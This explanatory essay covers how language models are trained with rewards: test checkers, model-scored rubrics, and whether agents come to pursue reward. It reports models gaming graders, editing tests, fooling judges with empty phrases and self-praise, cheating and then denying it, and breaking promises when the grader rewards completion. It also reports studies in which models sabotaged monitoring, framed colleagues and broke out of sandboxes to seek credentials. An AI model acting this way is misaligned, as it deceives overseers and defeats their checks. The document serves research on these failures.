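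Checkers also reject some correct answers. If the reference answer is 1/2, a program that compares text will give a response of 0.5 a reward of 0. To select correct maths solutions for fine-tuning, DeepSeek used software that compares mathematical expressions and can recognise such answers as equal.

Tests for programs take more work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems from two websites that don't publish their test cases, and had a language model write programs to generate tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, and from the rest kept those that exposed mistakes in known wrong solutions. The remaining tests are good at catching mistakes people had already made, but a policy trained on them could learn to write programs that are wrong in new ways and still pass.

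A policy can also earn rewards by changing the tests. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, describes an agent that has to repair a program and earns a reward if the automatic tests pass. If the agent can change the tests, it can make them pass without fixing the program and earn the same reward as for a genuine repair.

This kind of reward hacking seems to be common. CyberScoop reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested recent OpenAI and Anthropic models for cheating, every model tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

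### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A model that cheats on its tests writes bad code, and it might also learn to behave harmfully outside the tasks on which it trained. This broader harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Anthropic researchers studied this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025.

The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Claude's development where the cheats worked. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model's misalignment rose sharply on every misalignment test just as it learned to use the cheats, though nobody had trained or instructed it to be misaligned.

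Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training environments. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI reported a version with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used contest problems so hard that a strong model solved only about 5% of them, and left three known loopholes in the tests. A passing program earned 4 points and correct formatting earned 1.

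When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most of the settings tried. When the models' only information about the loopholes came from about 70,000 made-up documents, two of the four learned to use them.

The wider misalignment was much less consistent. One model with 7 billion weights that had learned from the documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials in a test for that behaviour, but its rates of misaligned behaviour on three other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Even its overall increase in misalignment is uncertain, because it also became slightly more misaligned when it trained with the loopholes closed. The increase was clearer for a model with 32 billion weights.

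In two of the four models, reading the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning took place. Anthropic had not seen this in its model. The early increase makes it harder to tell how much of the later misalignment came from practising the cheats and how much from reading about them.

Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons their results were weaker than Anthropic's. Three loopholes are easy to memorise, so the models may have learned them without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. Open models may also associate cheating less strongly with bad character, or Anthropic's training may differ in some unpublished way. The experiments therefore give good evidence that models learn to exploit loopholes in program tests, but weaker evidence about how often this changes their behaviour elsewhere.

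Anthropic found that it could largely prevent the spread with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the loopholes is acceptable. The idea is that a model learns less dishonesty from cheating when it has permission to cheat. The AISI researchers tried six versions of the prompt on one of their models, and it learned to hack with all of them. On two tests, misalignment was highest with the inoculation prompts, and the researchers call their results less clear than Anthropic's.

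A more direct remedy is to close the loopholes, though developers can close only the ones they know about. In runs where the prompt described the cheats, most models that could use them were more likely to sabotage monitoring or frame a colleague than versions trained with the loopholes closed.

A third approach, monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, may also be unreliable. In two comparisons, the model trained with a stronger KL penalty was more likely to describe an honest attempt in its reasoning and then cheat anyway. The researchers ran too few trials to claim that the penalty was the cause. A plausible explanation is that the penalty favours reasoning like the original model's, while the reward favours a program that passes.

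In a further experiment in August 2026, according to Exame, Anthropic again trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes, and the model learned to exploit them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model also broke out of an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. These actions are more serious than faking a test result, but the researchers had designed the environments to study this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it. Later that year, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe, and that reducing reward hacking was becoming harder.

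### Which tasks suit a checker

A checker works well when a program can test the result and the test is hard to pass without doing the task. An AIME problem meets both conditions. A code-repair task meets only the first if the agent can edit the tests, though developers can make cheating harder by running hidden tests on a machine the agent can't reach. A program can't test whether advice about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets is good, so that task doesn't meet the first condition.

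Whether an answer can be checked depends on more than its subject. In mathematics, DeepSeek could check numerical answers but not proofs. Of Karpathy's examples, a program rewritten from Java into Python is fairly easy to check by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The answer to a vague question about installing software can be checked if the agent can install it and see whether it works. The joke and the summary still have no such test, and developers have started using language models to grade this kind of output against written criteria.

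Even when a checker can grade a task, people may want more than it measures. Two programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how easy they are to read and maintain. A developer who rewards only passing tests relies on pretraining, or on some other reward, to make the code readable and maintainable.

### Why a checker is not the agent's utility function

A checker looks more like a utility function than a reward model does, because people write it and it gives each result a specific score. But like any other source of reward, it is part of the training program. When someone asks R1 to solve a new problem, there is usually no reference answer to check R1's answer against.

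GRPO also discards much of the information in a utility scale. Suppose a developer considers wrong answers very harmful and changes their reward from 0 to −10, while correct answers still earn 1. With two correct responses out of eight, the mean falls to −7.25 and the standard deviation rises to 4.76, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. The delivery robot took a different route when its owner changed the utility of a lost parcel, but changing the reward for wrong answers here would have no effect on training. To make the model more cautious, the developer would have to add a third possible reward, such as 0 for admitting it doesn't know. The sizes of the rewards would then affect which responses training favours.

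A coding agent can run tests while it works, and the results influence what it does next. But they reach the model only as text in its context. The model might respond to a failed test by correcting the program, changing the test or telling the user that it is stuck.

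## Rubrics written in words and scored by a model

No program can check advice about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, but a doctor can list what good advice should contain. Teachers call such a list of criteria a rubric. Developers now use rubrics to set rewards by having a language model, the judge, decide which criteria each response meets.

Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question has three criteria:

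| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Yes |
| Mentions the danger for people with kidney disease | 3 | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 2 | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7, and training uses it like any other reward.

### From general principles to a rubric for each question

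*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces the use of model-scored rubrics to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model compared pairs of responses according to written principles, such as preferring the less harmful one, and its choices replaced human comparisons in training a reward model. This saves a lot of human labelling, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that the reward then inherits the judging model's blind spots and biases.

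OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 came closer to a checklist. OpenAI broke its policy on refusals into short statements about a response, for example that it contains an apology or a judgemental remark. A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model.

Anthropic's principles applied to every prompt, but a rubric can instead list what a good answer to a single question should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested this at Scale AI on about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science.

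Experts would have needed a long time to write 40,000 rubrics, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write them. For each rubric, a model received a question and a reference answer and had to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric's two essential criteria are using the formula correctly and recommending about 150 units. Explaining why the first dose is only partial is labeled important, and interpreting one of the blood measurements is labeled optional.

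### Turning the grades into one number

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of calculating the reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program computes

r = Σ w_j × c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The check of a final answer in mathematics is a special case of this formula, with one criterion and a program as the judge.

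In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge determines how much each criterion counts.

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The policy wrote 16 responses to each question, and GRPO updated it using the responses' rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on an overall score that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric.

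On HealthBench, a test in which doctors wrote the criteria for 5,000 health conversations, the implicit version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the policy trained on the overall score. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was 7%. The GPQA-Diamond result is more convincing because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench responses. A policy that had learned to write what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well both in training and on HealthBench.

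A further experiment shows where the gain comes from. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubrics in this table used the implicit version.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
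| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the plain overall score and the best rubric. A rubric written without a reference answer was no better than showing the judge one, since the 0.3-point difference is too small to mean much. Rubrics seem to help most when they contain knowledge the judge lacks.

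Rubrics also made weaker judges more useful. With a judge of 7 billion weights, policies trained on the medical questions scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they scored 27.9% and 25.3%.

### How explicit the objective is

Rubrics resemble the explicit objectives that learned reward models had replaced, in that people can read and edit them. A doctor who reads the ibuprofen rubric can see that it doesn't mention stomach bleeding and add a criterion, which takes effect as soon as training resumes. Changing how a reward model scores responses usually means collecting more comparisons and training it again.

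Readers can also find mistakes in a written rubric. One chemistry rubric from Gunjal and colleagues gives a weight of 4 to explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The model that wrote the rubric copied the word from the question, where it is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The bicarbonate rubric has a pitfall that reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidity too fast, with a weight of −1. The researchers say that in training they worded pitfalls positively and gave them a weight of 0.9. If this pitfall had kept its original wording with the positive weight, the formula would have rewarded a response for leaving out the risks.

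The numerical weights mattered least, even though they are the part of a rubric that people can edit most precisely. The implicit version, in which no program adds up the weights, gave the best results overall. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. That increase may be noise, but the result is no evidence that the labels helped.

More importantly, a trained network still decides whether a response meets each criterion. If a response to the ibuprofen question says only that people with "other conditions" should be careful, a lenient judge may credit it with mentioning kidney disease and raise its reward from 0.7 to 1. A response that meets all three criteria but also recommends a dangerous dose earns a reward of 1 even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the rubric doesn't mention doses. Editing the rubric can correct that omission,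 but the lenient judgement comes from the judge's weights, which nobody can read.

### Criteria that the judge gets wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They trained policies on medical and science rubrics using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

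Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Some new credits are likely to be false because an unreliable judge can change its verdict even when the policy has barely changed. The increase with the weak judge is therefore better evidence than the false credits alone that the policy was learning to exploit that judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion weights showed a similar increase in medicine.

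The medical policies' HealthBench scores fit this explanation. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end.

The 53,447 false credits fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the response contained only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the response covered the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

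Policies can also address the judge directly. *AdvancedIF* (2025) used rubrics to teach models to follow instructions. In early experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave credit for them. The researchers trained the judge on human gradings and added two criteria to check whether a response tried to mislead the judge. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

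Some judges even accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases like "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then gave such responses to a range of judges. The judges only had to decide whether a response matched a reference answer, which should be easier than grading a rubric. The table gives the percentage of these responses that four judges accepted on one set of general questions.

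| Response | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 49.7 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| ":" | 49.2 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 0.5 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 70.5 | 15.4 | 23.8 | 4.1 |

Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, did much worse than the smaller model from the same family, so a larger judge isn't always safer. The researchers largely fixed the fault by training new judges on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. These judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, even those with phrases that weren't in their training data.

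A judge's weakness affects training only if the policy happens to write answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore estimates the risk before training by multiplying how often the policy writes a certain kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it. If 4% of responses are of that kind and the judge accepts 10% of them, one response in 250 earns a false reward. In the paper's setup, that meant about one false reward per training step and 300 over the whole run, roughly enough for a policy to exploit a deliberately flawed judge. Another judge would have given fewer than 0.17 false rewards per step to answers made up only of symbols or a repeated phrase, so the researchers didn't think a training run was worthwhile.

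Developers can also train the judge before they use it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained on responses that several leading models had each graded. The judge earned a reward for matching their median grade on each criterion. The median removes one model's odd mistakes but keeps any that most of the models share.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

A rubric can be incomplete even if the judge applies it perfectly. To measure this problem separately, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78% when they judged without them.

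Without rubrics, the panel rated responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 9% was on avoiding faults or on whether the claims were true. During training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42%, while its success on the rest fell slightly. Its responses became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs far more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

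These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining the policy with rebalanced rubrics. The judgments against the trained policy also came from language models. Asking them to rate conciseness may have led them to mark down long answers in general, though that would not easily explain the fall in factual correctness.

The result also casts doubt on the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is on things a response should contain, so a higher score could come from longer answers that are worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same conflict on HealthBench between judgments made with rubrics and those made without them.

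Negative criteria can fix this, but only if the person writing the rubric thinks of the fault in advance. Suppose the doctor adds "recommends an unsafe dose" to the ibuprofen rubric with a weight of −5. Under the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, a response earns 5 points for avoiding the fault. The response that met all three original criteria but gave a dangerous dose now scores 10/15 = 0.67 instead of 1. The response that left out kidney disease scores (7 + 5)/15 = 0.80 instead of 0.70, so the safer response now scores higher. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria, which they call pitfalls, from their rubrics, the HealthBench score didn't change. They suspect that the pitfalls, which a model had written, didn't cover the mistakes the policy actually made.

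Developers discover some omissions only during training. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a model that designs teaching slides. A judge that can see the slides supplies 60% of the reward, and written rules on things like overlapping elements and chart geometry supply the other 40%. When the chart rules became too demanding, the policy made fake charts out of styled text, to which those rules didn't apply. The developers added a penalty for fake charts. They wrote five versions of the rules in all, each closing a gap that the policy had just exploited.

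### Mixing rewards in 2026 models

Several reports on 2026 models describe a mixture of program checks, language-model judges and reward models trained on comparisons. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, explains why. Written rules are precise but cover only what someone can express as a rule. Reward models that output a number directly are efficient and give steady scores, but policies hack them more easily. Language-model judges are harder to hack, but their scores vary more. Z.ai combines all three so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. It also uses responses by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose.

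*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from another Chinese company, StepFun, assigns different rewards to different tasks:

- Programs check logic, code and whether the model has followed instructions.
- For science and mathematics, a language model decides whether the answer is right. In StepFun's tests, this gave results 2% better on average than a standard program for comparing mathematical answers.
- For open-ended requests, a model trained on pairs of responses estimates how likely the new response is to beat a fixed reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward. Invented citations and overconfident claims reduce the reward to zero.
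- For research reports, a judge marks each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

A language-model judge can supplement a rule-based check or replace it. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a program sends each piece of an agent's work to a rule-based check, a rubric or both, and a language model takes over if the check fails to run. A rubric can also catch errors that a working check misses. A program that compares only final answers in mathematics ignores the reasoning, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which rubrics penalise false steps in that reasoning.

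DeepSeek has changed its approach most since R1, whose final stage relied on two reward models for general requests. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer trains reward models of this kind. It still scores responses with programs and test cases where those work. For other tasks, the policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needs few human annotations and makes the scores highly robust. One obvious risk is that a model that lacks a fact is unlikely to catch the resulting error when it grades its own answer.

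DeepSeek also trains more than ten specialist models in this way, for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then combines them into one. The final model writes responses, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. The loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences from the specialists and contains no reward, so the rubrics and checks influence the final model only through what the specialists learned from them.

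### What closed developers do not disclose

Z.ai, StepFun and DeepSeek publish their models' weights and describe their training in some detail, though DeepSeek explains its rubrics in only one paragraph and doesn't quote any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and reveal much less about the rewards. Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's similar constitution for Claude lists the rubrics used in training, the models that applied them, the weight of each reward or the faults that policies exploited.

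Outside researchers therefore have to study rubric rewards on models they can train themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues used policies with between 7 and 32 billion weights in their experiments, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the largest closed models exploit their judges as much.

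## What the trained agent pursues

The reward models, checkers and judges used to train ChatGPT or Claude normally play no part when someone uses it. But the weights produced by that training may lead the model to favour some results over others. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might now be disposed to write working programs, to get tests to pass, or to do whatever it believes a grader is looking for. Good tests can't distinguish these dispositions, because the same program satisfies all three. They lead to different behaviour when the tests are poor or nobody is grading.

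### Reward as a cause and as a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that the way reinforcement learning works does not imply that a sufficiently capable agent trained with it will pursue reward for its own sake. Many researchers had expected that such an agent would.

In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before the reward, the robot's network was recognising rubbish and moving an arm, so the update strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later realises it could press the button itself. Training has never strengthened a decision made in order to get a reward, so this discovery gives the robot no motive to press the button. It may even have a motive not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

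Training selects for anything that always accompanies the reward as strongly as it selects for aiming at the reward itself. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects earns as much as one that wants the reward. This weakens the reply that training must produce agents that aim for reward because it keeps whatever earns the most. Turner also thinks the same argument would wrongly imply that people care mainly about genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it.

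Turner also denies that reward is a kind of utility function. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to each other, whereas a reward determines what training reinforces. In GRPO, for example, when there are only two possible rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the updates.

The argument covers methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly. Turner noted that he hadn't analysed how pretraining a language model first would affect the argument, and it probably matters a good deal. Unlike the rubbish robot, which starts training with no information about rewards, a language model has already been trained on text about graders and test scores. It can therefore write "the tests probably check for this" early in reinforcement learning, and if a high reward follows, training strengthens that way of reasoning. Turner has since accepted this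 point, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce an agent that cares mainly about reward.

### How an agent could learn to pursue reward

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on the backflip, objected in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He expects an agent that understands the world well to earn more reward by choosing actions it thinks will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. If so, training should gradually favour agents that pursue reward. Lukas Finnveden added that an agent trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent might come to value the task early on, while the task and the reward still coincide, and that other features of training might preserve this even if pursuing reward earned slightly more. The disagreement is partly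 about how often completing the task and maximising reward require different actions during training, which surely varies by task.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, raises another objection. A learning algorithm that does no planning can still produce a network that tracks reward. If a machine has two levers and only the left one gives a high reward, a simple network with no input, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one.

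Suppose the network receives its recent pulls and payouts as input, and the experimenter swaps the levers many times during training. Once training ends, the network's weights no longer change, but after a swap it still pulls the wrong lever only a few times before switching to the right one.

We can calculate when the network should switch levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the results so far make it 99% likely that the network is on the good lever. A failure to get a reward is four times as likely on the bad lever, so each failure multiplies the odds of being on the wrong lever by four. After three failures in a row, the odds are still 99 to 64 in favour of staying, but after four they are 256 to 99 in favour of switching. REINFORCE doesn't include this calculation, but a network it trains for long enough can learn to behave as if it were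 doing it. If the input also shows which lever is the good one, the network can learn to use that information and doesn't need failures to tell when to switch.

Language-model agents are more like the second network than the first. Their context records what has happened so far and often contains clues about scoring, such as test files or a description of what counts as finished.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

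OpenAI saw a model use such clues while training its reasoning model o3, in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. By the end, according to OpenAI, the model sometimes reasoned about graders and oversight so elaborately that researchers found it hard to tell whether it thought it was in training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions during capabilities training. In another test, a late version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

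In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use "reward-seeking" for the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Written reasoning is a poor way to measure this, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and the reasoning it writes often doesn't match its behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly.

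The researchers fine-tuned models on made-up memos, news articles and textbooks that presented the grader's preference as fact, with about 4,600 documents for each belief. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. The researchers began with harmless points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

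Each experiment used two copies of a model. The first copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader preferred double quotes and its leadership preferred single quotes. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader prefers double, leadership single) − R(grader prefers single, leadership double)

where R is the share of programs in which that copy mostly used double quotes. If the shares were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The second party is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may infer that everyone else shares it, and use double quotes to please users. Models made inferences of this kind in the researchers' early experiments.

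The researchers tested four successive versions of o3 from the training run, making 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader over each of the leadership, users and a fictional EU law grew during training. Their preferences among those three changed much less. The increase in preference for the grader was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some of the other tests.

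They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise. In each column, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
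|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents in the first column hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change it. This is a concern for anyone who tests models for honesty, because a model could pass by inferring that honesty earns a high score. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

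To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on program tests. With this training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points to 86 for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. They also trained three models, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On the simplest test, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Changes between versions of a model are therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap.

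The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and the versions tested had not received the safety training that a released model gets. Most of the tasks were short coding problems. The researchers also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked, so failing to find reward-seeking in a new model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't seek reward.

The study doesn't show that o3 was what Turner calls a reward optimiser, which would reliably choose getting the reward over finishing the task if it could do only one. A reward-seeker in the study's sense may value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Cheating doesn't prove reward-seeking. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about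 the reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it thinks the grader wants it to.

Some evidence comes from other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the model didn't mention grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests.

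### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A model might also have preferences that don't depend on any grader. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' choices fit a single scale of value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, showed models two at a time and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled several answers to get the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

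They then fitted a utility to each outcome with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ_x and variance σ_x², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%. This resembles the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, but here the choices come from the language model itself, and each outcome has its own amount of uncertainty.

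Utility functions fit the choices of more capable models better. These models were more decisive and less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples tested formed such a cycle. More capable models' choices among lotteries were also closer to those predicted from the expected utilities of the prizes. Some of the fitted values were alarming. GPT-4o's, for example, were lower for lives in the United States than for lives in Pakistan.

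These results depend on how the questions are asked. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no way to answer that two lives count equally. If it always picks the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, though it may just be choosing by position. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions and relabelled the options, and report that the utilities stayed similar. But larger changes of format may matter more. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, studied surveys of language models' cultural values and found that the answers were unstable across formats and that small changes in method could alter the conclusions.

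The fitted utilities probably summarize fairly well how large models answer this kind of question. It is much less certain that they would predict what an agent does with a real budget or tool. To find out, researchers would have to fit the utilities in one setting and test them in a very different one.

Even a fitted utility function that predicted a model's choices well would differ from the planning robot's, which the robot uses to choose its actions. Changing a number in a table of fitted utilities doesn't change the model's behavior, because the table only describes that behavior. Mazeika and colleagues found that simple probes could estimate an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity, which shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it to choose. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the activity and checking whether the choices change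 as the utilities predict.

### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will end up acting as if it maximised expected utility. They point to the losses an agent can suffer if it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, such as paying for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. They expect a capable agent to notice such losses and correct the preferences that cause them, or its developers to train those preferences away. An agent with no such preferences left would satisfy the axioms, and could therefore be described by a utility function. Many who accept this argument also predict that the agent will seek money, computing power and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

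In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent can avoid these losses without satisfying all the axioms. Completeness is the easiest axiom to do without. Suppose an agent prefers a delivery at 10:50 to one at 11:00, but has no preference between either one and a noon delivery that avoids a busy school crossing. The agent isn't indifferent between the 11:00 and noon deliveries, because then it would prefer the 10:50 delivery to the noon one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the noon delivery the same utility as both of the others, which have different utilities.

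The agent can avoid being exploited by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Otherwise, it might swap the 10:50 delivery for the noon one and then swap that for the 11:00 one, ending up with something worse than it had at the start. Under this rule, once it has given up the 10:50 delivery, it refuses the 11:00 one and keeps the noon one.

The agent's choices depend on its history, not on a fixed ranking of deliveries. After this particular sequence of offers, it acts as if it preferred noon to 11:00, so its preferences have in effect become complete. But an agent that had never had the 10:50 option could still choose either noon or 11:00.

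Another reply is that the axioms rule out very little, even if we accept all of them. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that they don't imply goal-directed behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to histories in which it always twitches and 0 to all others. Nobody could exploit this robot, but it has no use for money or computing power. An agent could also assign high utility to following certain rules, or care only about one narrow task. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess at a superhuman level while considering only legal moves.

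We therefore can't predict what a capable agent will want from the theorem alone. The more serious worry is that agents trained on the outcomes of long tasks may come to pursue outcomes with few limits on how they achieve them, since developers can often check an outcome more easily than the way an agent reached it. Mazeika and colleagues found greater consistency in larger models, which fits this worry, but those models may instead have learned to give consistent answers to questionnaires.

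### Agents that consult a score

Developers can also make the running agent's choices depend directly on a score. The simplest way is best-of-n, in which an assistant could write 16 replies to the ibuprofen question and send the one that a reward model rates highest. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* reasonably calls best-of-n optimising for reward.

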